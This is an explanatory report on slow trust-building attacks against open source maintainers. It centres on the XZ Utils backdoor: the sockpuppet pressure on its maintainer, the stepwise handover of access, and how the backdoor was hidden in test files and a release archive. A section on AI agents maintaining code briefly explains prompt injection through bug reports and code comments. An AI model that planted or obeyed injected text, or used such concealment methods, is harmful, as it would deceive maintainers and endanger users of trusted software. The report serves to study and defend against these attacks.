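# Slow trust-building attacks on open source maintainers, and what changes when AI agents maintain code

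## Maintainers, access rights and AI agents in open source

Open source software is software whose source code anyone may read, change and share. Most projects keep their code on a public hosting site, the largest of which is GitHub. Each project depends on its maintainers, the people (or, in principle, AI agents) who decide which changes to accept and when to release a new version. Banks, hospitals and governments run open source code, usually without paying for it and often without knowing they have it. An attacker who gets harmful code into a widely used project can therefore reach all of them at once. Security researchers call this a supply-chain attack because it reaches victims through software they already trust and install.

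Many attackers who target open source projects steal a maintainer's password. In a slow trust-building attack, someone instead does useful work on a project under the same identity for months or years to gain access rights that they mean to abuse. The best documented case is the backdoor in the compression library XZ Utils, discovered in March 2024. Whether AI changes the odds of such an attack depends on how code moves through a project, who may move it, how tired those people are, and how much of their work they have already automated.

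### From a pull request to the user's machine

Someone who wants to change a project on GitHub copies its repository (the store of its code and history), edits the copy and opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change with a written description. Automated tests usually run on the proposal. A maintainer reads the differences between the old and new code, asks questions, and then either closes the pull request or merges it, which makes the change part of the project. Most users receive the change only at the next release, when a maintainer gives the current code a version number, packs it into an archive, often signs the archive with a cryptographic key, and publishes it. The archive's files may differ from the repository's because release tools commonly add generated files, and few people compare the two.

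How a new release reaches users depends on the kind of software. Package registries such as npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python, take uploads straight from the project. Other developers' tools then fetch the newest version that fits their settings, sometimes within minutes and without anyone reviewing it again. Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora add a packager, who builds the project's release for the distribution and normally lets it spend time in a development or testing branch before it reaches the stable version that most servers run. But a packager may look after dozens of packages, and mostly checks that each one builds and works because there isn't time to read every changed line.

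A small library can end up on millions of machines because programs reuse other programs' code, which in turn reuses more. The average cloud workload includes over 500 such dependencies, many of them maintained by unpaid volunteers, according to GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale* (2025). GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) reports that a single production service can have hundreds or even thousands of indirect dependencies alone. Compression and logging tools tend to be deep in these chains of dependencies, and hardly anyone chooses them directly because they arrive with other software. When a severe but accidental flaw in Log4j, a logging library for Java, became public in December 2021, companies everywhere had to search their systems to find out whether they used the library.

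### The steps of access

Projects usually hand out rights in stages, and each stage lets a person do more before anyone else looks.

Anyone with an account can be a contributor, which means reporting bugs, commenting and opening pull requests. Contributors do almost all of this in public, apart from writing privately to the maintainer, and their code doesn't enter the project until someone else merges it. Many projects next let a helpful regular triage bugs by labelling reports, marking duplicates and closing reports that lead nowhere. Triagers can't change the code, but they have some influence over what the maintainer hears about, because few people read closed reports, even though the closing stays on record.

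Commit access is the right to change a project's code without another person's approval. Every change still enters the public history, but other people read it afterwards, if at all. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of coding agents' performance fixes, shows that this can be routine even in a busy project such as the data tool Airbyte. Of 162 pull requests by people, 152 were merged. Someone other than the author approved 17 of the 162, and their authors merged 136 of the remaining 145 themselves. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that about 14% of merged human pull requests in their sample of GitHub projects had received no human review. A project can require a second approval for every merge, but a project with only one maintainer has nobody to give it.

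A person with release rights can publish new versions. This is the first step at which someone can send users code that no reviewer had a chance to see, because whoever builds the release archive can add code that was never in the repository. Some projects reduce this risk by having an automated public process build their releases, but someone with the right permissions can usually edit that process too.

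The last kind of access is control of the project's website and accounts, which means the domain name, the download page, the mailing list, the account on the hosting site, and the address where outsiders report security holes. Whoever holds these can replace a download, add or remove other maintainers, and read security reports before anyone else does. They might then suppress a report about their own backdoor.

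Small projects rarely grant access rights in separate steps. One person often holds every right, and a newcomer may receive several in a single friendly exchange of emails. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, points out that the malicious releases of XZ Utils and those of the Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through npm packages, came from developer accounts that were already trusted. Many projects tightened their limits on submissions from strangers in 2026, but these limits don't restrict trusted accounts.

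### Who maintains the code

Most maintainers are volunteers. In mid-2024 Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers on behalf of business users, surveyed more than 400 of them and published the main result as *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*. *Many open source maintainers quit*, Lippert's article on the same survey, reports that only around 12% could make a living from their open source work. OpenUK's *Open Source Skills Report 2026* still puts the unpaid share at around 60%.

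Maintainers also tend to work alone. Tidelift's *Open source maintenance can be stressful lonely and financially unrewarding* reports that 44% of respondents to what appears to be its late-2022 survey were solo maintainers, and a further 20% had one colleague. *Maintainer burnout is real*, by Grams, reports that almost 60% of the maintainers in the late-2022 survey had quit a project or considered it. Sonar, which republished the findings under the same title, splits this group into 22% who had quit and 36% who had considered it. Burnout was a reason for 44%, behind competing priorities and loss of interest. The respondents were people willing to fill in a survey about maintaining software, and some of the answers are four years old, so the exact shares are less reliable than the general picture.

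*BurnRiSc* (2026), a proposal for spotting burnout from public project records, attributes burnout to how the work is arranged. Users who pay nothing can make unlimited requests, and no manager can reassign the work. Often the only relief is another volunteer. In *AI made open source fun again*, Balter (2026) describes making just seven commits (recorded code changes) in 2023 to his own WordPress plugin, now fifteen years old, and credits a stranger with keeping it alive. Many healthy projects have a similar story. Giving access rights to a capable stranger is usually sensible, which is a large part of why a slow trust-building attack is hard to tell from a sincere offer of help.

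### What AI-written pull requests have added

Language models have made code easy to produce, but somebody still has to read it. In May 2026, GitHub's *Welcome to Maintainer Month* reported that merged pull requests on the site had nearly doubled in a year.

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, November 2026) counts pull requests that maintainers themselves called "slop", the common word for low-value generated content. The researchers searched 10,000 popular, mature repositories for pull requests whose title or label contained "slop" or a similar term, removed 173 false matches by hand, and kept 1,786. The earliest dates from July 2024. Of those kept, 13 were opened in September 2025, 50 in October, and 342 in May 2026, after which the monthly number held roughly steady until the data end in July.

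All 1,786 pull requests came from 76 repositories, and two of those, Hugging Face's transformers library and the Python package click, account for about 42% of the total. Maintainers merged 11. They closed half of the rejected ones within about six hours, and in 439 cases gave no reason. They cited suspected malicious code three times. The true volume must be higher, since the count misses projects that close such pull requests without using the word "slop". Some of the rise may also reflect the word's growing use. Less than 1% of the sampled projects had flagged any slop, which suggests that the burden is severe for a few projects and, so far, small for the rest.

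In October, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) published *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries. They recruited respondents through public repositories and LinkedIn, so the answers cover company work as well as open source. Since AI-authored pull requests became common in their projects, 77.8% reported having more pull requests to review, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. Low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were a major problem for 25.9%.

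Rahman and colleagues also asked how willing people would be to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed its automated tests, first if a person had written it and then if an AI had. For a rewrite meant to leave the program's behaviour unchanged, the share who were likely to accept fell from 52.3% to 19.7%. For documentation, it fell from 85.4% to 66.9%. For security-sensitive code, it was already very low at 8.4% and fell to 5.4%. The AI question always came second and mentioned human explanation, which probably enlarged the gaps. Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, and they may act differently in practice, for example when they are tired.

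Not every maintainer is unhappy with AI contributions. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that AI plays some part in about 80% of the pull requests to his terminal library, and says that over the past year the fixes have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right. This improves the library, but it also means that competent code from unknown accounts is now common.

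### AI agents as reviewers and co-maintainers

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. A coding agent can read a repository, edit files, run the tests and open a pull request. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes such agents as working with limited or no human intervention. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories and found agents producing over 320,000 commits a month. That is a minimum, because many agents work under their user's name. A search for official bot accounts alone would have found 3.3% of the commits the researchers could trace to one popular agent, Claude Code.

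Agents also work on the maintainers' side, where the important difference is what they are allowed to do. An AI reviewer comments on, approves or rejects pull requests, while an AI co-maintainer can itself merge changes, publish releases or change who has access. A person can still catch an AI reviewer's mistake before the code is merged, but a co-maintainer's mistake is already in the project. This difference shrinks when a project merges automatically once the AI reviewer approves, or when the person who merges has stopped reading the changes.

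AI reviewers are now common. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, from March 2026, reports that the company's own reviewer, Copilot, does more than one in five code reviews on the site, and that over 12,000 organisations run it on every pull request. An outside study, *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026), gives a lower figure because it counts only identifiable AI reviews on public pull requests written by agents. It found them on 8.8% of 2.83 million such pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of these pull requests with an AI review rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to roughly 80,000 in the third.

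People mostly treat these reviews as advice, and often decline it. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that developers accepted 36.4% of reviews from CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, and rejected 56.3%. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which covered 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects, found that developers adopted suggestions from people more often than suggestions from AI. But sometimes the AI review is the only one on record. In crewAI, a framework for building agents, 220 of 283 agent-written pull requests carried a comment from a maintainer's account announcing a review by "a crew of AI Agents". No other third party commented on 162 of those 220, according to *Merged, Not Measured*.

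AI co-maintainers in the strict sense are harder to find. More often, maintainers use AI to sort issues, spot duplicates and add labels, as GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026) describes. Some projects go much further. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes teams of agents that triage a pull request, reproduce the bug, write the fix and review it, then hand the result to a human to merge. One of these projects, Vercel's AI SDK, has over 20 million downloads a week and had a backlog of almost 800 pull requests in June. Balter also gives his agents the chores, but he reads every change and makes the decisions himself. Agents also work downstream, assembling the packages for Fedora Hummingbird, according to RedMonk's *Somebody is always paying the token bill* (2026). None of these sources gives the number of agents with merge or release rights, so it is unknown.

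Studies disagree about how much human reviewers still read. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the 14% level for human-written ones by early 2026, though they warn that such trends can reverse under equally defensible ways of counting. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which looked only at AI research repositories, found that human review fell below 30% for people who run fleets of agents, from about 50% in early 2024. Review comments per thousand lines of code in those repositories also fell by more than half between early 2024 and June 2026, whether or not AI had helped to write the code. This looks more like formal review continuing while reviewers read less than like a recovery.

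Someone who wants to influence an AI agent can try prompt injection, which means placing text where the agent will read it, such as in a bug report or a code comment, and wording it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. This can work because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is examining as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them.

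Persistent memory means notes or records that an AI agent keeps and rereads in later sessions. Copilot's reviewer has a form of this memory. GitHub says the reviewer can reuse what it flagged in one part of a project when it reviews later changes.

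## The XZ Utils backdoor, 2021 to 2024

XZ Utils is a free set of programs for compressing files, built around a library called liblzma that other software can load. Lasse Collin, a programmer in Finland, designed its file format with some help between 2005 and 2008, and the format became a common way to compress source code and Linux kernels. By 2021 he was maintaining the project alone and without pay. A contributor using the name Jia Tan then spent more than two years helping him, gained nearly every right on the project, and in February 2024 published a version containing a backdoor. Nobody has established whether one person or several used the name.

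The standard chronology is *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), which Russ Cox, a researcher at Google, compiled from emails, commits and bug reports within days of the discovery. Przymus and Durieux (2025) examined 1,020 commits, 307 mailing list messages and 2,944 GitHub events for *Wolves in the Repository*. Collin has reviewed Tan's changes one by one and publishes his notes on the website of Tukaani, the project behind XZ Utils. The three accounts give the same course of events but differ on some dates and on who did what.

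### Useful patches, October 2021 to April 2022

When Tan arrived, about ten people were active on the project's chat channel, and Przymus and Durieux describe the preceding months as stagnation. Tan's first message to the mailing list, on 29 October 2021, offered a settings file for text editors. A second patch came a month later, and more followed. Cox finds nothing wrong with them even in retrospect. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024), written soon after the discovery, also reports no known malicious content in the early contributions. Collin merged the first of Tan's code on 7 February 2022. It was a small safety improvement of the kind maintainers welcome, adding checks for missing data to part of liblzma.

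Tan also reviewed other people's patches and, according to Przymus and Durieux, did a reasonable job even when the code was fairly complicated. These reviews may have helped a maintainer working alone more than Tan's own patches did, since a competent review saves the maintainer some of the time needed to read a patch.

Tan's GitHub account would have looked like an ordinary developer's. According to *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, published on Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, the account dates from January 2021 and went on to contribute to several other projects. One contribution, from November 2021, looks worse in hindsight because it made libarchive, a library for reading archive files, use a less safe version of one function. Nobody objected at the time, and *On the critical path to implant backdoors* leaves open whether the change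 was connected to XZ.

By mid-April 2022 Collin had merged four of Tan's patches. Tan still had no rights in the project beyond those of any other contributor.

### Pressure on the maintainer, April to June 2022

Tan sent another patch on 19 April. Three days later, according to Cox, a newcomer called Jigar Kumar began to complain that Collin hadn't merged it. "Patches spend years on this mailing list," Kumar wrote in an early message. On 19 May a second newcomer, Dennis Ens, asked whether the Java version of XZ still had a maintainer. Collin apologised the same day for being slow. He added that Tan had been helping him off the list and might have a bigger role in future, because his own resources were too limited.

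The messages got harsher in June. Kumar told Ens that there would be no progress "until there is new maintainer". Collin answered that he hadn't lost interest, but that his ability to care had been "fairly limited mostly due to longterm mental health issues", and reminded the list that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". A week later Kumar wrote, "Right now you choke your repo." Ens expressed sympathy about Collin's health, told him that "its important to be aware of your own limits", and asked why he didn't hand one of the two versions of XZ to someone else. On 22 June Kumar asked Tan, "Why can't you commit this yourself?" Collin replied on 29 June that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already" and that a change of maintainers was under way.

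The dates suggest that the pressure mattered somewhat less than Cox implies in concluding that it worked. Collin first spoke of a bigger role for Tan on 19 May, when Kumar had sent only a few messages and Ens had asked one fairly polite question. He said it was because Tan had helped him in private. The emails of the following month probably hurried a decision he was already close to making, and would have made it awkward to change his mind.

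The complaints were also largely true. Patches were waiting, as Collin admitted, and many volunteer maintainers get similar messages from users who aren't planning an attack. Przymus and Durieux count eight new names on the mailing list in this phase, compared with 29 people active before it, and six of the eight never wrote in any other phase. Some of the eight were surely ordinary users, because real activity was rising too. The project had 65 commits thanking somebody for help, compared with a median of 16 in earlier years. Collin had no easy way to tell the two hostile strangers from the other people taking a new interest in his software.

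### The handover, October 2022 to January 2024

From September 2022, Tan wrote to the mailing list with some authority about the upcoming 5.4.0 release and tracked its open issues. Collin then handed over rights one at a time. The table counts days from Tan's first patch. Collin hasn't explained each decision publicly, so the last column lists what he could see at the time.

| Date | Right gained | What made it look reasonable |
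|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2022 (day 364) | Membership of the project's organisation on GitHub, a step towards maintainer rights | Private help, and Tan's work on planning the release |
| 30 November 2022 (day 397) | A copy of every bug report sent to the project, and a public listing as maintainer | Tan was already following up the open issues |
| 30 December 2022 (day 427) | Commit access, by this date at the latest | Nearly eleven months of merged patches |
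| 18 March 2023 (day 505) | Signing the mark in the repository that identifies a version, starting with 5.4.2 | Several months of work as co-maintainer |
| 20 March 2023 (day 507) | Receiving the bugs found by OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service | Tan was by now handling much of the maintenance |
| From version 5.4.3 | Building and signing the release archives | Tan and Collin had shared the work on 5.4.2 |
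| 19 January 2024 (day 812) | Control of the project's web page | A user had opened an issue that prompted a move to GitHub's hosting |

The accounts disagree about Tan's first release. Cox says Tan built 5.4.2 in March 2023, while Przymus and Durieux date the first release to 13 December 2022. According to Collin's notes, Tan signed the version tag for 5.4.2, but Collin built and signed the release archive himself. Who built the archive matters because the attacker later hid the backdoor's trigger in one. By Collin's account, 5.4.3 was the first release in which Tan could have done this. Collin has since checked Tan's archives for 5.4.3 to 5.4.6 and for an update to the older 5.2 series, and found them clean.

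The sources also disagree about the move to GitHub. Cox says Tan joined the organisation there in October 2022, whereas Przymus and Durieux say Tan created both the organisation and the repository on 12 December. Either way, development moved from a server that only Collin controlled to a site where Tan also had rights. In *xz backdoor*, written under his account name, Larhzu, Collin says Tan never had access to the main Tukaani website or to the repositories on Collin's own server.

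Collin's notes describe a busy and sometimes irritable collaboration during this period, in which he rewrote Tan's code, reverted changes he disliked, and gave in on a few matters of taste because Tan kept insisting. In May 2023, a mistake reached the main branch because Collin commented in the chat slightly too late, and Tan reversed it. This behavior made Tan hard to tell from a real colleague, since most real colleagues also argue, make mistakes and accept correction.

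Much of Tan's work was routine. Przymus and Durieux classified every line Tan changed and found more documentation and translation than program code. Counting lines inflates the share of translations, because updating one language can change hundreds of lines at once. Tan also answered users' questions, announced releases and maintained the automated tests, and became more active in these roles than Collin. Such work needs little knowledge of compression, attracts little scrutiny and keeps a contributor visible to the maintainer.

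Collin had one moment of doubt, before the release of 5.4.5, when he noticed that the archive recorded the wrong file owners and permissions. Tan had probably run the wrong packing command, but he wouldn't admit to this simple mistake, even though doing so would have ended Collin's questions. Collin built his own archive, compared the two, found nothing else wrong and let the release go ahead. The same comparison for 5.6.0 would probably have exposed the backdoor.

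The attack depended on a change made in 2023. On 22 June an account named Hans Jansen proposed that liblzma use ifunc, a feature that lets a library choose the best version of a function for the processor when a program starts. The stated purpose was a small gain in speed. Collin reworked the code and Tan merged the result. In July Tan turned ifunc off in OSS-Fuzz's builds, saying that it clashed with one of the testing tools, and this change, like the first, could have been innocent.

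### How the backdoor worked

The attacker split the backdoor between the public repository and the release archive, so that neither part did anything by itself.

Most of the backdoor's code was in test files. Developers test compression programs on damaged and unusual compressed files, which nobody can read by eye. According to a note in the XZ repository, written long before Tan arrived, many of its test files were made by hand and had no better source than the files themselves. On 23 February 2024 Tan added several more, two of which contained disguised backdoor code. Building XZ from the repository still produced a clean copy, because nothing in the repository unpacked those two files.

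The instruction to unpack them was in a build script that wasn't in the repository, only in the archive for version 5.6.0, which Tan built and published the next day, day 848. The script was an altered copy of a standard one, so it didn't stand out among the archive's other generated files. When a Linux distribution's packager built XZ from the archive, the script checked whether it was running on a common type of 64-bit Linux machine and as part of a Debian or Red Hat style package build. If so, it unpacked the hidden code and built it into liblzma. Otherwise it did nothing, so a researcher who built the software by hand would probably have seen nothing wrong.

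The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to most Linux servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma itself, but Debian, Fedora and several other distributions had modified it to notify systemd, the program that starts and supervises services, when it was ready. That modification loaded a systemd library, which loaded liblzma. The attacker's code therefore entered OpenSSH through a modification and a library that OpenSSH's developers had not chosen.

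Once there, the code used the ifunc feature to run before the system locked certain tables in memory against changes. It replaced the function that checks one kind of login key with its own version. Only someone with a particular secret key could then use the backdoor, which let them run commands on the machine without logging in. Ordinary users still logged in as before.

### The push into Linux distributions

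Tan now needed distributions to adopt the new version quickly. Debian put 5.6.0 into its development branch on 26 February, and the next day Tan began emailing a packager at Red Hat to get it into Fedora 40. Two developments then threatened the backdoor. On 29 February, a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma automatically, as part of a routine effort to slim the library down. The systemd project accepted the change on 5 March, which would have cut the backdoor's route to OpenSSH as soon as distributions adopted it. Meanwhile, Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors, had begun to report problems in the new liblzma on Red Hat's systems.

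The backdoor was causing the Valgrind errors. Tan published a false explanation and a false fix on 8 March, quietly changed the test files on 9 March to remove the real cause, and released 5.6.1 the same day. Users who had seen the errors now had good reason to upgrade to 5.6.1, which contained a repaired backdoor.

Hans Jansen came back on 25 March to ask Debian to adopt 5.6.1, and two other unknown accounts supported the request within about a day. One Debian contributor objected to someone other than the package's maintainer uploading a whole new version, and asked whether that maintainer was still active. One of the new accounts replied that the maintainer hadn't uploaded anything in five years and asked, "can this just be fixed?" The exchange, which Securelist prints, closely resembles the one with Collin two years earlier. Both times, strangers spoke up for frustrated users and used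 a maintainer's absence as a reason to skip a slower process. Debian took the update on 27 March, and the next day Tan filed a similar request with Ubuntu.

On 20 March, Collin proposed to the Linux kernel developers that he and Tan be listed as maintainers of the kernel's own copy of the XZ code. Cox sees no sign that Collin acted in bad faith, but the listing would have helped Tan send changes to the kernel.

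### A slow login

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor by accident. He was running Debian's development branch and noticed that remote logins were using a lot of processor time. He also remembered some odd Valgrind errors. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports that a failed login attempt took 0.299 seconds before the update and 0.807 seconds after it. The hidden code searched through tables of function names in memory to find the one it was designed to replace, which slowed logins enough for him to notice.

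Freund first assumed that somebody had tampered with Debian's package, then found the same files in the project's own releases. He didn't report the problem to XZ Utils, because someone inside the project appeared to be responsible. A report to the project's published address would have reached Tan as well as Collin. Freund told Debian and a private mailing list for Linux distributions on 28 March, and published his findings on 29 March 2024, day 882. GitHub suspended both maintainers' accounts and restored Collin's a few days later.

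The backdoored versions had reached Debian's development and testing branches, Fedora's development branch and the Fedora 40 beta, but neither distribution's stable releases. In *XZ Utils Backdoor* (Schneier on Security, 2024), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier says the backdoor was discovered weeks before it would have reached Debian and Red Hat. That is a fair estimate for Fedora 40 and Ubuntu 24.04, both due in April 2024. Debian's stable version was further away, since it normally takes new software versions only at a major release, and the next one came in August 2025. Przymus and Durieux suggest that the attacker timed the attack for a Red Hat release at the end of April, but this is a guess based on the dates. They know of no case of anyone using the backdoor. In August 2025 the security company Binarly found that at least 35 images on Docker Hub, a public store of ready-made system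 images, still contained it. Debian left its own images there as a historical record.

### Eight malicious commits

After the discovery, Collin had to review everything Tan had contributed. He marked nearly all of it as sound, sometimes with a complaint about style. Przymus and Durieux count eight malicious commits. Collin wrote in his statement that he would also have had to drop eight commits to purge the malicious files from the project's history. He left the files there because they are harmless without the trigger, and released a clean version on 29 May 2024.

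For comparison, Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, counted 690 commits with Tan as author. That total is somewhat inflated because it includes changes the project copied between branches, but it puts the eight malicious commits at a little over 1% of the commits. A detector that wrongly flagged one honest commit in a hundred would have raised about seven false alarms over Tan's work alone, and many thousands across all the projects that had no attacker. Przymus and Durieux date the first malicious commit to 22 January 2024, day 815. Before then, even a reviewer who read every commit Tan made to XZ, and judged each one correctly, would have concluded that Tan was a good contributor.

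The eight commits were not conspicuous either. Collin's notes describe the January commit, which prepared for the backdoor, as closely resembling the legitimate code next to it. Tan once used a remark by Collin about a technical setting as an excuse to update part of the backdoor. Tan said the 9 March change to the test files made them easier to reproduce, which would normally be good practice. The trigger was never in a commit. Arch Linux and Haiku, two other operating systems, responded to the discovery of the backdoor by building XZ from its repository instead of the project's archives.

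In late February Tan also sabotaged a build file by adding a full stop, which silently switched off the check for Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program may do. This weakened the xz program itself and was unrelated to the OpenSSH backdoor. Cox can't say what it was for, but it may have been preparation for a second attack.

Someone looking for signs of the attack before 2024 would have found more evidence in the changes of access. Within eighteen months, one person whom nobody had met could view or control the project's bug reports, automated test results, release archives and web page, although many honest handovers look the same.

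### What remains uncertain

Most reports treat Kumar and Ens as sockpuppets, invented people run by someone else to look like independent voices. The evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs's observation that many of the email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in stolen data, where most long-used addresses eventually turn up. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack* (2024) reports that where the accounts used the encrypted mail service Proton, their keys dated from the day of their first message to the list or a few days before. It adds that users can replace their keys, so the accounts might have been older. Securelist sees similar spelling and grammar mistakes in the messages from Tan, Kumar and Ens.

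However, Przymus and Durieux looked for direct links between the accounts and found none. An administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept that the pattern was consistent with sockpuppets but could also be coincidence. *Closing the Chain* (2025), a study of attack techniques, still calls Kumar and Ens "suspected" sockpuppets. The evidence against Jansen is stronger, because the account supplied a feature the backdoor needed and returned nine months later to promote the backdoored version, but Przymus and Durieux leave open whether the feature was a genuine improvement.

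Tan may not have planned the attack from the start. Securelist considers three explanations. In two of them, a team or a single person ran the whole campaign for years. In the third, Tan was a genuine contributor whom a small team manipulated in early 2024, and Kumar and Ens were merely rude. As some evidence for the third, the malicious commits of February and March 2024 came at hours well outside the account's usual pattern. This might mean that somebody else was using the account, though a rush or a division of labour within a team would also explain it. Freund thought it less likely that an intruder had taken over Tan's computer, because Tan had discussed the false fixes on several mailing lists for weeks.

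A long plan is still the best explanation. The strangers who pressed Collin in 2022 and those who pressed Debian in 2024 behaved the same way, used similar throwaway addresses and left no trace elsewhere. Without such a plan, both groups would have to be a coincidence. If the third explanation were right, however, someone would have corrupted an honest maintainer, and checking newcomers' motives more carefully would not have prevented the attack.

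Nobody has publicly shown who was behind the name. Colomar made an early attempt to find out, using the time zones recorded in Tan's commits. Nearly all were set to eight hours ahead of Greenwich, which covers China, the Philippines and several other places, but fourteen were set to two or three hours ahead. From these, Colomar built a theory about visits to a particular country's intelligence service. Down (2024) objected on the same mailing list that nobody verifies these settings and that any competent agency would have disguised them. Two days after his first message, Colomar found an error in part of his analysis with the help of a script by Bachmeyer (2024). Some of the suspicious times were Collin's and had carried over when Tan reorganised Collin's commits. According to his notes, Collin also made two of the other suspicious commits himself, under Tan's name and by agreement. Colomar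 had singled out these two as unusually large.

Other guesses rest on the quality of the work. Schneier thinks the skill and patience involved suggest a state was responsible, and the security researcher Dave Aitel thought the attack resembled the methods of APT29, a group widely linked to Russian foreign intelligence. But patience and skill are weak evidence that a government was involved, and even weaker evidence that it was a particular one. Mastronardi (2026) says in *Half a Second*, a book-length account last updated in July 2026, that the operator has never been identified and may never be.

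The most important missing evidence is about how Tan persuaded Collin to share the project. Collin says Tan's help off the mailing list made him think of sharing it, but their conversations there are private. Przymus and Durieux had no access to them, and had only part of the project's chat history. Collin has promised an article on how the backdoor got into the releases, but as of August 2026 he hadn't published it.

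## What counts as a slow trust-building attack

Other attackers have used parts of the XZ method without the rest. One took over a package whose owner was tired of it, others befriended a maintainer in order to break into his computer, and a company simply bought the web address it needed. Each of these calls for a different defence, so it helps to define a slow trust-building attack narrowly. It meets three conditions:

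- Someone earns standing in a project by doing real work under a lasting identity.
- A maintainer who is free to refuse gives them rights because of that standing.
- They already mean to abuse those rights while they are earning them.

The rights needn't be formal. If a maintainer has stopped reading a regular contributor's patches before merging them, that contributor has something very close to commit access, even if the project's settings don't grant it.

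XZ Utils clearly meets the conditions on standing and rights. We can only infer that Tan meant harm from the start, but the inference is a good one. If a small team corrupted an honest Tan in early 2024, which is one explanation Securelist considered, then XZ Utils falls outside the definition, even though it is the best documented case. The table compares it with similar cases.

| Case | Standing earned by real work | Rights given because of it | Harm intended beforehand |
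|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils, 2021 to 2024 | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| event-stream, 2018 | Very little | Given, but mostly because the owner wanted to stop | Probably |
| "Hypocrite commits" to Linux, 2020 | None | None given | Deceit, but no plan to exploit the flaws |
| polyfill.io, 2024 | None | Bought | Probably |
| axios, 2026 | None | Stolen | Yes |
| colors and node-ipc, 2022 | Yes | The authors already had them | Apparently not |

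### Standing earned by real work

Dominic Tarr owned 422 packages on npm, according to the security company Snyk (2018), including event-stream, a JavaScript toolkit for handling streams of data. By 2018 he had lost interest in event-stream, but almost 4,000 packages still used it directly or through another package, by Wayne's count. He gave publishing rights to a user called right9ctrl, who added a new dependency containing hidden code. *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues) describes this code as designed to collect account details from certain Bitcoin wallets when it ran inside the Copay app. Estimates of downloads of the harmful version range from 8 million to over 12 million, though it could steal only from Copay users.

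Tarr responded within days in *statement on event-stream compromise* (dominictarr, 2018), answering a commenter who wondered why anybody would hand a popular package to a stranger. He wrote that a maintainer gets "literally nothing" from the work once it stops being fun. He had shared publishing rights before, as many npm authors did, and the newcomer "looked like someone who was actually trying to help me".

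This explanation has little to do with what right9ctrl had done for the project. Tarr wanted to be rid of the package, and npm authors customarily gave such rights away. A rule requiring a year of merged work before anyone could publish releases would have stopped right9ctrl, or at least made the theft much slower, but Tan would have met that requirement. CNCF TAG Security's *The event-stream vulnerability* classes the incident as a malicious maintainer attack. That category would also cover XZ and an author who sabotages their own package, because it is based on who did the harm and not on how they came to be in a position to do it.

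*On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, by Wu and Lu at the University of Minnesota, studies an attacker with no standing in the project, who may never have sent a patch before, can't merge anything, and offers only small fixes from a throwaway account. Large programs contain many places where some of the conditions for a security hole are present but one is missing. A patch that fixes a minor bug nearby can supply the missing condition, and Wu and Lu call such a patch a hypocrite commit. They found more than 6,000 suitable places in the Linux kernel for one common type of flaw, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released.

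In August 2020, Wu and Lu tried the method on the Linux kernel's maintainers. In *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* (2020), they say that they sent three patches of fewer than five lines each. As soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they pointed out the flaw, asked the maintainer not to apply the patch, and supplied a correct version. None of the flawed patches entered the kernel. The kernel's advisory board later published a timeline, quoted in Machek's *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021), that lists five emails from two false identities, though some of the emails may have been corrections or second versions. Three patches are far too few to estimate how often the method would work, but they suggest that a stranger can sometimes get a flawed change past a competent reviewer.

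An attacker who works this way has to deceive a reviewer with every change. Earning trusted standing in a project is worth years of effort because it can let the attacker release code without review, as happened with the XZ release archives.

### Rights given by choice

Axios is a JavaScript library for making web requests, and its packages are downloaded over 100 million times a week. About two weeks before the March 2026 attack on Axios, somebody posing as the founder of a real company contacted Jason Saayman, the library's lead maintainer. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces Saayman's account of what followed. The supposed founder invited him to a private chat workspace with the company's branding, staff profiles and links to its LinkedIn posts. Saayman then joined a video meeting with what seemed to be a group of colleagues. During the meeting, a message said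 that something on his computer was out of date, and the update he installed gave the attackers remote control of the machine.

They used his npm login to publish two harmful versions on 31 March. When users reported the problem, the attackers used his account to delete the reports. Another member of the project noticed, warned the community and contacted npm, which removed both versions within three hours after the first one appeared. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Saayman has confirmed the attackers were UNC1069, a North Korean group.

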